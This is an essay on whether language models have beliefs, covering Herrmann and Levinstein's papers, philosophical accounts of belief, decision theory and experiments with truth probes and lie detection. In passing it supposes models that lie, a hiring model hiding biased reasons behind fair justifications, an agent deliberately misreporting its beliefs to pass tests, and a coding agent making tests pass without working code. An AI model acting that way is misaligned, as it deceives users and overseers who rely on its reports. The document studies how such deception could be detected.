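# Daniel A. Herrmann on the conceptual obstacles to attributing beliefs to language models

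## Herrmann's question and the background to it

Daniel A. Herrmann is a philosopher and assistant professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. He works on artificial intelligence and on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent chooses under uncertainty. While at the University of California, Irvine, and then at the University of Groningen, he wrote two papers with Benjamin A. Levinstein, a philosopher at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, on whether large language models have beliefs and how anyone could tell. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are programs that developers train to predict the next piece of a text and usually train further to give answers people want.

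The first paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, came out as a preprint in June 2023. In it, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two published methods for reading a model's beliefs off its inner workings, found that both failed in simple cases, and then asked whether models have beliefs at all. The journal version, published under the same title in *Philosophical Studies* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2025), takes up the question of belief before the experiments. The new order helps because a reader of the preprint could easily take the failed measurements as a reason to doubt that there was anything to measure.

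The second paper, Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (*Minds and Machines*, 2024), is more constructive. They propose four conditions that an inner state of a model should meet before anyone calls it belief-like. Herrmann's page on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists a newer paper on how to work out an AI system's beliefs, desires and meanings from the computational facts about it.

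Although they say there is no lie detector for language models, Levinstein and Herrmann think it is an open question whether models have beliefs, and call it "largely an empirical matter". Keeping track of what is true might help a program predict, so they reject the argument that a program built to predict words cannot have beliefs. They are equally open to finding that models have nothing worth calling a belief. The obstacles they stress are in finding and measuring beliefs. Even if a model has beliefs, a method that seems to read them may be picking up something else.

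The word "largely" is needed because an experiment can find beliefs only if someone has first said what counts as a belief, and philosophers disagree about that. Their disagreement is easier to follow with some idea of what goes on inside a model.

### From a sentence to a prediction

Herrmann and Levinstein use the unfinished sentence "New Orleans is in" as an example. The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For simplicity, each word here is treated as one token. The program then replaces each word with a list of numbers. The list for "New" might begin 0.1, 0.3, −0.2, and in a real model it has thousands of entries. The lists pass through a series of processing stages called layers. Meta's LLaMA 30b, the model in the 2023 experiments, has 60 layers. The list that the model computes for a word at a given layer is called that word's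 activation, though Herrmann and Levinstein often say "embedding".

At each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier words to later ones, so the activation for "Orleans" can take in information from "New", and the activation for "in" can draw on the whole phrase. Then a small neural network transforms each activation separately. Information never moves from later words to earlier ones, so the activation for "New" contains nothing from "Orleans". The model predicts the next word using only the last word's activation at the last layer, so any information it has computed about the city must reach that activation to affect the prediction.

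The model outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. To produce longer text, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

Developers train a language model in two phases, which set the numbers that determine its output. In the first phase, they give the model the start of a text, such as a Wikipedia article, and adjust the numbers slightly so that the model would give the actual next word a higher probability next time. In the second, people rate different answers to the same prompt, and developers adjust the model to give answers more like the highly rated ones. Neither phase scores the model on whether it believes what it writes.

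Suppose the model gives "Louisiana" a probability of 0.7 as the next word after "New Orleans is in". This is a prediction about the text, which is different from being 70% sure that New Orleans is in Louisiana. Philosophers call a degree of belief in a statement a credence, and it runs from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The probabilities of all the words that could come next must add up to 1, so a higher probability for "the", "southeastern" or "trouble" leaves less for the other words, including "Louisiana". Credences in the matching statements don't have to share a total in this way. A person can be almost certain both that New Orleans is in Louisiana and that it is in the United States. A next-word probability can also change while the credence stays the same. If the text opens as a comic story about a lost tourist, for example, "Texas" might become a good prediction.

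"Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, so anyone who believes one believes the other. But they are different strings of words, and a language model assigns them different probabilities at every step. So if models have credences, nobody can determine them simply by looking at the output.

### Four accounts of belief

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), philosophers use "belief" for the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case, for example that there is a coffee mug on the desk. Four accounts of what it takes to have a belief are relevant to language models.

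On the decision-theoretic account, an agent's beliefs are the credences that, combined with its desires, explain its choices. For example, someone carries an umbrella because she thinks rain is likely and wants to stay dry. A theorist can infer an agent's credences and desires from a rich enough set of its preferences, without knowing what is inside its head.

On the dispositional account, to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and react in the ways typical of that belief. A person who believes it is raining will tend to say so when asked, plan around it, and be surprised to step out into sunshine. But these tendencies depend on what else is in the person's mind. Someone who likes getting wet leaves the umbrella at home, and a Muscovite who thought Stalin's purges wrong in 1937 had good reason to keep quiet. Many later dispositionalists therefore count private reactions too,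 such as silent inner speech and felt surprise. This lets them say that the Muscovite held the belief despite his silence, but it makes the account much harder to apply to a language model, where it's unclear what would count as a private reaction.

According to the representational account, believing something means having an inner state that stands for it and plays the right role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, forgets about it for days, and then mentions it to a daughter during a video about molluscs. Something stored in Kai's head caused the remark. To count as a belief, the stored state must also be available for drawing conclusions and making plans. Most philosophers of mind probably accept the bulk of this account.

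Interpretationists, the best known of whom are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has whatever beliefs the best overall interpretation of it assigns. If Heddy boards up her windows, makes phone calls and stocks up on provisions, an observer can see a pattern in her actions by supposing that she believes a hurricane may be coming. For Dennett, there is nothing more to her having the belief than her actions fitting this pattern. He accepts that, on this view, a sufficiently sophisticated chess computer would have beliefs. He and Davidson also accept that two incompatible interpretations may fit equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which is right.

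Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether New Orleans is in Louisiana, and does equally well on thousands of similar questions. Researchers search the whole model and find no inner state that marks the statement as true. Does the model believe that New Orleans is in Louisiana?

A representationalist has to deny that the model has the belief, however good its answers are, because the inner state is missing. A dispositionalist will want to know how far the pattern extends. If the model would also route a road trip correctly and object to a map that put the city in Texas, the missing inner state hardly matters. An interpretationist will ask whether the belief explains the model's behaviour as a whole better than a rival account does, for instance that the model repeats whatever its training text contained most often. The decision theorist can't give a verdict yet, because the answers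 reveal beliefs only together with preferences. A "yes" from a system that aims at truth is evidence of something different from a "yes" from a system that aims to please, and Herrmann and Levinstein think it unclear whether models have preferences.

The philosophical literature includes a version of this case with a humanlike subject. Rudolfo, an alien of unknown construction, steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, although nobody knows how he works inside. People who are inclined to agree should hesitate to deny that the model has beliefs merely because the search found nothing, though they can still point out that Rudolfo does much more than answer questions.

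Herrmann and Levinstein look for an inner state that marks sentences as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and that the model uses to work out what to write. In a footnote to *Still no lie detector for language models*, they add that if this tracking of truth guides action, it makes sense to call it belief. They know that many accounts of belief don't require such a state, but they have a practical reason for looking inside. We have a great deal of human behaviour to go on but, until recently, could see almost nothing of the brain. They think the reverse is true of models, because there is little behaviour to go on but researchers can inspect every activation, alter one and watch the output change, and then start again from the same state. If the search fails, they conclude that talk of belief would probably not be very useful, whereas a representationalist would conclude that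 the model has no beliefs.

How thin the behaviour is depends on the system. The description fits a chatbot of 2023 better than a language agent, which uses a language model to decide what to do and stores what it has learned as ordinary sentences. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies the philosophical accounts of belief to such agents and concludes that a wide range of these accounts allow them to have beliefs. Even the philosopher Jerry Fodor's representational account seems to be satisfied, because the stored sentences have meanings and directly shape what the agent does. But those sentences are in the agent's memory, outside the model's activations, so an agent could pass the representational test while the bare model inside it fails. Philosophers who tie belief closely to the workings of human psychology may still deny that a system built so differently has beliefs.

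Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, argue that behaviour should have the central role that the representational approach gives to inner states. Their disagreement with that approach is partly about which evidence is better and partly about the old question of what belief is.

### Why not just ask?

Levinstein and Herrmann give several reasons why asking a language model what it believes doesn't work well. Models often state falsehoods with great conviction. A model also processes a question about its beliefs as more text to continue, so it will probably produce a reasonable answer of the kind that training favoured rather than consult an activation that records its opinion. Anything in the prompt, or missing from it, can affect the reply. Economists have raised a similar worry about people, that subjects in well-known experiments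 on the framing of choices may have taken the experimenter's phrasing as a hint. Offering a model money for honest forecasts doesn't help either, because the model can't receive it.

Lies make the problem worse. If a model writes that New Orleans is in Texas, it could be mistaken or lying, and the words would be the same. *Defining Strategic Deception* (Thormann, 2026) starts from the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A detector can catch errors by checking statements against the facts, but to catch lies it has to compare what a model says with what the model believes, so it needs a way to identify the belief without relying on the model's own word.

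Herrmann and Levinstein give the practical example of a company that uses a model to interview job applicants, recommend whom to hire and justify its choices. The justification could sound fair even if the model had internally based its choices on race or gender, and reading more of its explanations wouldn't be enough to tell whether it had.

This is where probes come in. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to read some property, such as truth, from a model's activations. To build one, they might proceed as follows:

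1. They collect sentences whose truth they already know, such as "New Orleans is in Louisiana" and "New Orleans is in Texas".
2. They run each sentence through the model and copy out the activation for the last word at a late layer. Only the last word's activation can draw on the whole sentence, and a model seems more likely to assess truth after it has dealt with grammar and meaning.
3. They feed that list of numbers to the probe, which never sees the sentence itself and returns a number between 0 and 1.
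4. They adjust the probe until it gives numbers near 1 for the true sentences and near 0 for the false ones.

Another kind of probe is trained without labels to give consistent numbers to a sentence and its denial. Researchers hope to use both kinds on new sentences, including ones whose truth nobody knows. If the model asserts a sentence and the probe returns a number near 0, the model may be lying.

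There are decent reasons to take this seriously. Researchers have used probes and similar methods to recover grammatical features from language models, and the board state from a model trained on the game Othello. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) considers probing as one route to a more ambitious goal he calls thought logging, which is keeping a running record of all the relevant beliefs, desires and similar attitudes in an AI system.

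But belief may be harder to probe for than the state of an Othello board. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (2025) warns against assuming that a state like belief corresponds to a single variable inside the model, and says we would be lucky if it did. Even if such a variable exists, a probe's builders need some way to tell that they have found it. Herrmann and Levinstein compare a probe to a brain scan that shows whether a person thinks a claim is true. A scientist could calibrate the scan on volunteers who have no reason to lie about what they believe. No such group exists for a language model, so the builders label the training sentences by whether they are true and have to assume that the model's beliefs match the labels.

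## What decision theory says about belief in language models

The best-known case against beliefs in language models begins with how developers train them. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, describe a language model as a system that stitches words together according to the probabilities with which they combine, without any model of the world or of the reader's mind. Murray Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, allows that a model contains information in the way an encyclopedia does. But someone who says that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi is south of Rwanda is using a figure of speech, and Shanahan thinks the same is true of a bare language model. In steps, the argument is roughly this:

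1. All a language model does is predict which words are likely to follow which.
2. The inner workings of a system that does only this can't be sensitive to whether sentences are true.
3. A system has beliefs only if it can tell truth from falsehood.
4. So a language model has no beliefs.

Levinstein and Herrmann accept the first step as a description of a model's output and don't dispute the third. They reject the second because it infers how a system works from what its training rewards, and telling true from false could be a good way to predict words.

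They take the general point from decision theory, where the standard model of rational choice is expected utility. For each option a, an agent considers every possible state s of the world, multiplies the value to her of the result (its utility, u(a, s)) by her credence that the world is in that state, P(s), and adds up the products. The option's expected utility is therefore Σ P(s) × u(a, s), and she picks the option with the highest total. She needs the credences to calculate this total, even though she cares only about utility.

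Levinstein and Herrmann's example is an investor who wants only profit. Suppose she can buy shares that will gain $30 if regulators approve a company's new drug and lose $20 if they don't. If her credence in approval is p, her expected profit is 30p − 20(1 − p), or 50p − 20, so she should buy only if p is above 0.4. She can be "just maximising profit" and still have beliefs about the drug.

Evolution provides a parallel. Natural selection favours whatever spreads an organism's genes, yet it produced creatures that track the truth, at least in some domains. The philosopher W. V. Quine wrote that creatures that always generalise wrongly have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind".

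A language model is closer to the evolutionary case than to the investor. The investor herself wants profit. A model's developers want it to predict well, but the trained model may want nothing. In a footnote, Levinstein and Herrmann set aside the difference between what training rewards and what the trained system pursues. That difference hardly matters for evolution, since people evolved good eyesight without having to want to spread their genes.

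### When tracking the truth doesn't pay

These examples show that a system built for some other purpose can have beliefs, but not that any language model does, and Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim that one does. They cite evolutionary models by Peter Godfrey-Smith, Elliott Sober, Christopher Stephens and Rory Smead, in which a creature does better by learning about its surroundings under some conditions and worse under others. Smead also describes strategic interactions in which a creature gains by misperceiving the payoffs.

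Learning can fail to improve decisions. Suppose 90% of the berries in a forest are safe, and a bird can smell poison but is wrong one time in five. A bird that goes by smell chooses correctly 80% of the time, while one that eats every berry chooses correctly 90% of the time. If eating a poisonous berry and leaving a safe one are equally bad mistakes, even a perfect reasoner would ignore the smell, because a berry that smells poisonous has only a 31% chance of being poisonous.

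For a language model, what matters is whether the facts help to predict what people write. Often they do. If a text contains the total of an unusual invoice, the best way to predict the number is to add up the items. But people also repeat myths. One of the datasets that Levinstein and Herrmann used includes the statement that humans have five senses, which they point out isn't clearly true. (People also sense balance, temperature and the position of their limbs.)

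Suppose that of every 100 texts that give the number of human senses, 90 say "five" and 10 say "more than five". The usual penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. A model that gives "five" a probability of 0.9 and "more" a probability of 0.1 has an average penalty of about 0.33. Reversing the probabilities, which favours the more accurate answer, raises the average penalty to about 2.08. This training therefore pushes the model towards writing the myth, whatever information about physiology it has encoded. Later training on people's ratings of answers could push the model either way, depending on whether the raters know that "five" is wrong.

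The model can improve on 0.9 by using clues about the writer. The next word is almost certainly "five" in a children's book, but probably not in a neuroscience textbook. The LessWrong essay *implications of simulators* argues that a speaker's beliefs are critical for predicting the speaker's next words, so the best possible models are likely to simulate those beliefs. Such a model would represent what the children's author and the neuroscientist each believe, and it could do so without recording which of them is right. A record of the facts might still help it predict what well-informed writers will say about points that its training text never covered.

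### Models of the world

Levinstein and Herrmann also concede that they have answered only part of the original argument. Bender and Shanahan both worry that a language model has no model of the world, and so contains nothing that could count as a belief about it. Even if some inner state correlates with truth, a sceptic can reply that the state isn't truth-apt, meaning that it can't be true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest looking for latent variables, unobserved quantities that a model uses to help it predict. Someone predicting coin tosses, for instance, might estimate the coin's bias, which nobody observes directly. Levinstein and Herrmann would be fairly surprised if language models used no latent variables, but they leave open whether using them would amount to having a model of the world.

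Levinstein is more confident in a later paper with Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation. A system's inner states must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and have emerged from a process like natural selection.

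Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) describe in *Emergent World Representations*. The researchers trained it on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or the board. They could use probes on its activations to identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they edited the activations to change the board, the predicted moves changed too. Every game of Othello starts with one of four moves, and the model did equally well on games with an opening that the researchers had left out of its training.

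*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* (Shai and colleagues, 2024) reports a result that comes even closer to credences. The models were trained on artificial data, symbols generated by a process whose states they never saw. The arrangement of their activations matched the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those hidden states.

So training for prediction can produce an inner model of whatever generates the data. But Goldstein and Levinstein grant that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar, which makes it less clear that tracking the board counts as modelling the physical world. They also cite evidence that some of Othello-GPT's success comes from a collection of rules of thumb. Othello also differs from the case of the five senses, because the position on the board determines which moves are legal, whereas facts about the senses get into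 text only through writers, who may be mistaken.

A separate worry is symbol grounding, the problem of how words could mean anything to a system that has only encountered other words. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagine a brilliant octopus that listens in on the cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' small talk. When one of them invents a catapult and describes it, the octopus, which has never seen anything on the islands, can't understand what the catapult is.

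Goldstein and Levinstein have no strong opinion about the octopus, but they don't think the worry rules out representation. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that text shapes a model's activations, so the activations are causally connected to cats, though indirectly. A barometer reading represents a coming storm even though neither causes the other, since falling air pressure causes both. Many current models also take in images, so an objection to purely textual systems wouldn't apply to them.

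If these replies work, a model's inner states can be about the world. Nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on whether models have them inconclusive.

### Why not offer a bet?

Decision theorists use representation theorems to infer an agent's beliefs from her choices. Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey each proved a version. In Savage's, if an agent's preferences are consistent enough, she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities, and the theorist can call those probabilities her credences. Consistency requires, among other things, that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C.

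For example, someone who would rather get a dollar if it rains than a dollar if the home team wins thinks rain is more likely. The theorist can measure her credence in rain by comparing the rain bet with one that pays a dollar if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If 70 of the balls are red and she is indifferent between the two bets, her credence in rain is 0.7.

All of this assumes that she wants the dollar, but Herrmann and Levinstein doubt whether models have preferences. If a model switches its choice when someone rewords the prompt, it lacks the stable preferences that the theorem requires.

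The other common method is to pay for forecasts. Under the Brier score, someone who reports a credence of x in a statement receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Suppose her real credence is 0.7. If she reports 0.7, her expected payment is

0.7 × (1 − 0.3²) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7²) = 0.637 + 0.153 = $0.79.

If she exaggerates and reports 0.9, it is

0.7 × (1 − 0.1²) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.693 + 0.057 = $0.75.

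If she reports x, her expected payment is 0.79 − (x − 0.7)², so any report other than 0.7 lowers it. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper.

A language model can't collect the payment and, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, might not care about money even if it had a bank account. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tried something close to such a payment. They asked GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for probabilities, and told the models that their answers would be scored with a squared-error rule. Except with Llama, the answers shifted about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the ordinary question. These models may already have been reporting honestly, or the promised score may have had no effect on them.

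The penalty used in training does affect a model. This logarithmic penalty is strictly proper, but it rewards honest probabilities for the next word rather than honest reports of credence.

### Reading beliefs off behaviour

Some philosophers don't think the failure of bets is a reason to look inside a model. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) note in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that, for interpretationists, patterns in behaviour are enough for belief. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, Goldstein and Lederman (2025) set out a view on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

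This may count too many things as having beliefs, since one could predict a thermometer by supposing that it believes the room is warm. Dennett answers, as *AI Wellbeing* explains, that attributing beliefs to a system must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. Even so, the paper concludes that many interpretationist and dispositional accounts attribute beliefs to systems much simpler than language agents. Berger, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, accepts that consequence for a broader notion, the "g-belief", which he defines only by its role in guiding behaviour. On this definition, language models have g-beliefs, and thermostats have them in a very limited way.

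In *Going Whole Hog*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) argue more directly. They infer that ChatGPT has beliefs and desires from its ability to answer questions and make suggestions. A sceptic won't grant that ChatGPT answers questions if answering means telling someone what you take to be true, and if it only means producing suitable words, a search engine does it too.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs and desires. A slight change in a prompt's wording can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to find one set of beliefs that explains all its behaviour. Goldstein and Lederman instead treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, as Goldstein explains in a comment on the newsletter pauldfr. Alternatively, a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing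 the user, and tell people different things while its beliefs stay the same. But then its words would be poor evidence of its beliefs.

### Comparing what models say with what they choose

Yamin and colleagues found a way to test a model's stated beliefs without knowing its preferences. They used four medical tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children, with 200 cases in each. They asked the model for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate conversation asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

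If the stated probability is the credence behind the decision, it should reflect all the model's information about whether the patient is ill. Among patients given a 30% chance of illness, for example, those the model diagnoses should be ill no more often than those it doesn't. If they are ill more often, the decisions contain information missing from the stated probability. This happened in all 16 combinations of model and task, although the amount of missing information varied. Using the decision along with the stated probability, rather than the probability alone, reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5 or 6% for the others.

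They also checked whether decisions shifted in the right direction as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did so in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama on fever. The other six were borderline. The researchers present their work as a practical version of Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use, which requires a belief-like state to help determine what the model does. A model that passed would behave like some roughly rational agent with the stated credence, but this would not prove that it has that credence.

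In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how much of a model's behaviour a single number can predict. They took 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked a model 16 questions, three about probability and 13 that required a decision. Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. In one prompt they told the model to act if the probability was above a third, in another they told it that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and in another they offered it a bet at 2 to 1.

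They estimated one number between 0 and 1 from some of the answers, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two numbers did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the decisions over 90% as well as all the other answers together did. Weaker models were less consistent and often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was presented as a bet, an effect that largely disappeared in the strongest models.

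These bets avoid part of Herrmann and Levinstein's objection because the model only has to follow the instructions about the stakes, not want the money.

It's less clear that the number is a belief. A kidney risk formula's answers also depend on one number, and few people would say that the formula believes anything. Wilder agrees in a newsletter essay that predictability isn't enough. He thinks the predictions have to come from treating the system as a roughly rational agent, because anyone can rationalise any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences. For the strongest models, the predictions stayed accurate for wordings and subject areas that the researchers hadn't used to fit their method, which counts in favour of attributing beliefs to them. But a model that always estimated what a typical doctor would say, and acted on the estimate, would look just as coherent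 as a model with its own opinion.

Smolin and Wilder also looked at which system has the beliefs. They had two models reason about each case five times and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. This somewhat supports the idea that each conversation is a separate agent. But answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped predict answers that followed another, so the conversations have a good deal in common.

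### The agents of 2026

In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein argued for looking inside models partly on the grounds that models don't plan long-term and that their behaviour is quite limited. That is no longer true of agents built on these models. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that divide a large job into parts, edit several files, run tests and revise the plan when something fails. They find it natural to explain this behaviour by the agent's goals and its beliefs about the code. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also found evidence of planning inside a model. Claude 3.5 Haiku activates possible rhymes before it writes the line that leads to them.

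Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless have three reservations. Users set the agents' goals, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and training may have left competing tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires.

The point about users seems to count more against desires than against beliefs. A builder who takes her goals from a client still has beliefs about the house. Knowing an agent's goal also makes its beliefs easier to infer, because explaining a choice takes both beliefs and desires, and we don't know the desires when a model chooses between bets. If an agent told to fix a bug opens one file out of hundreds, it probably expects to find the bug there. Lack of memory limits how long a belief can last, but people forget things too. The patchwork is a bigger problem, because we can infer the belief from the choice of file only if the agent is trying to fix the bug. It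 might instead be trying to make the tests pass, whether or not the code works.

There is now much more behaviour to study, so a shortage of it is a weaker reason for examining a model's internals. Deception is a stronger reason because, as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge, a sophisticated enough agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass their tests.

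## Whether a probe reads the model's own credence

A probe could expose a model that misreports its beliefs, but only if the probe's output tracks what the model believes. It could fail to do so in three main ways. The probe might have learned a property that merely coincides with truth in the training sentences. It might predict the truth well from information that the model uses differently. Or, if researchers trained it only to be consistent, it might have found a consistent set of opinions that belongs to someone other than the model.

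### Sentences everyone agrees on

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained and tested probes on about 6,000 labelled sentences covering six topics: animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning about one topic.

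Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment in 2023 on three late layers of LLaMA 30b. On scientific facts, their probes were right 81 to 83% of the time. Then they negated the sentences, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%, worse than chance. A probe that ignored "doesn't" would be wrong about a negation whenever it was right about the original, so it would score about 18%. These probes seem to have only partly accounted for the negation.

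Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original science sentences and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data and trained new probes. Accuracy on the negated science sentences rose only to between 53 and 60%.

Probes have since done better on newer models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on negations. They counted a probe as successful if it ranked true negations above false ones more often than chance. By this low standard, the probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six with the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues therefore attribute the 2023 failure to the model, not the probes.

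How well a probe works also depends on the layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". The probes ranked negated sentences almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10 of a 32-layer Llama model, but ranked them well in the middle layers. The choice of layer can't fully explain the 2023 result, because Levinstein and Herrmann were already using late layers.

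So the negation failure is mostly evidence about an older model, but the reasoning behind the experiment has held up better. Training a probe this way requires sentences that researchers can label with confidence, which rules out "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices". The true sentences that remain also tend to be commonly believed, easy to check online and written in the style of Wikipedia. A probe that had learned "true and commonly believed" would do as well on them as one that had learned "true".

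Image classifiers have a similar problem. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, the classifier may call a cow on sand a camel. Researchers can fix this by adding photographs of cows on sand. Similarly, they can add well-documented myths to a probe's training sentences to separate truth from common belief. But every label records somebody's judgement, so "accepted by the people who wrote the labels" will always fit the training data at least as well as "true" does, and better if the labellers make mistakes, as they arguably did with the sentence about five senses. The difference hardly matters while the model has no information that the labellers lack. If it had such information, a probe for truth would be most valuable on the questions it covered, and a probe for the labellers' opinions would be useless there.

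Bao and colleagues did show that probes don't create the pattern themselves. Probes separated true from false sentences perfectly on a trained Llama model, but did little better than chance when the researchers replaced the model's weights with random ones. Training had therefore put something in the activations that correlates with truth on those sentences, though it could still be tracking what people commonly believe. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts did much worse on sentences that require several steps, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. Either the probes had learned something narrower than truth, or the model hadn't worked out the answer.

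### A forecast the uncle doesn't act on

Even a probe that is accurate about the world may not measure the model's credence. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with the example of an uncle who is always wrong about shares.

Suppose a woman is paid to forecast share prices but knows nothing about them, so she asks her uncle. He is 80% sure that a certain share will rise. Only 20% of the shares he was 80% sure about have risen, so she forecasts 20%. If she is paid by the Brier score, she can expect to earn $0.84, compared with $0.48 if she had repeated his figure. Her forecast is well founded and depends entirely on his opinion, but 20% isn't his credence, since he thinks the share will probably rise and buys it.

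A probe is in the niece's position. Training penalises the probe for inaccurate outputs, so it learns to turn the activations into the best forecast it can, even if that means reversing the model's own interpretation of them. Suppose a model mistakenly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Training would penalise a probe that read this belief correctly, because the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is labelled false.

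Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that accuracy isn't enough, and turn to three conditions that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). For a pattern of activations to represent a property, such as truth:

- the pattern must carry information about the property (information);
- the model must use the pattern to do its task (use);
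- it must be possible for the pattern to get the property wrong (misrepresentation).

The niece's forecast carries information about the share, but it fails the condition of use because her uncle acts on his own 80%. Training a probe doesn't test for use. To test for it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model behaves differently.

The misrepresentation condition is more controversial. Harding includes it because representing something correctly should explain a system's successes, and misrepresenting it should explain its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts an information condition nearly identical to Harding's but rejects this one, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. The uncle's mistaken belief, for instance, explains his loss only if he also wanted a profit and bought the share.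 Whatever the right account of representation, a lie detector needs a state that can be wrong, because if the state always matched the facts, the detector would flag every honest mistake as a lie.

### Consistency without labels

Collin Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a sentence and its negation can't both be true. In a simple version, it works like this:

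1. Researchers write pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat".
2. They collect the activations for both sentences and rescale them to remove the general difference between sentences with and without "not".
3. They train a probe that gives the two sentences scores p⁺ and p⁻, each between 0 and 1, by minimising the average of this penalty over all the pairs:

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

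The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the scores add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is the square of the lower score. Without it, a probe could achieve zero loss by scoring every sentence 0.5.

The confidence loss also prevents the scores from being credences. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.6 in the first sentence and 0.4 in the second. A probe that output these numbers would have a penalty of 0 + 0.4² = 0.16. If it output 0.99 and 0.01, the penalty would be 0.0001. Training pushes the scores towards the extremes whatever the model's credence is, so at best they show which sentence the model accepts, not how confident it is. A strictly proper scoring rule would solve this problem, but researchers can apply one only if they know which sentences are true, so they would need labels again.

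Burns and colleagues reported accuracy often above 80%, slightly better than the models' own answers. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b, the penalties were low but accuracy was only 50 to 57%. The lowest possible accuracy is 50%, because the method doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true" and researchers choose whichever works better. Despite the rescaling, the probe had learned to detect the word "not". At the last layer, its average score was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one, although about half of each group were true.

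In the journal version, Levinstein and Herrmann add that this happened only with probes that were small neural networks. Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, couldn't detect the negations after rescaling and instead learned other patterns that gave a low penalty but had nothing to do with truth.

Better sets of sentences can help a probe separate truth from negation. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) describes a related method that compares sentences differing in both the country they name and whether they contain a negation. In Llama-2, the method found separate patterns for truth and negation.

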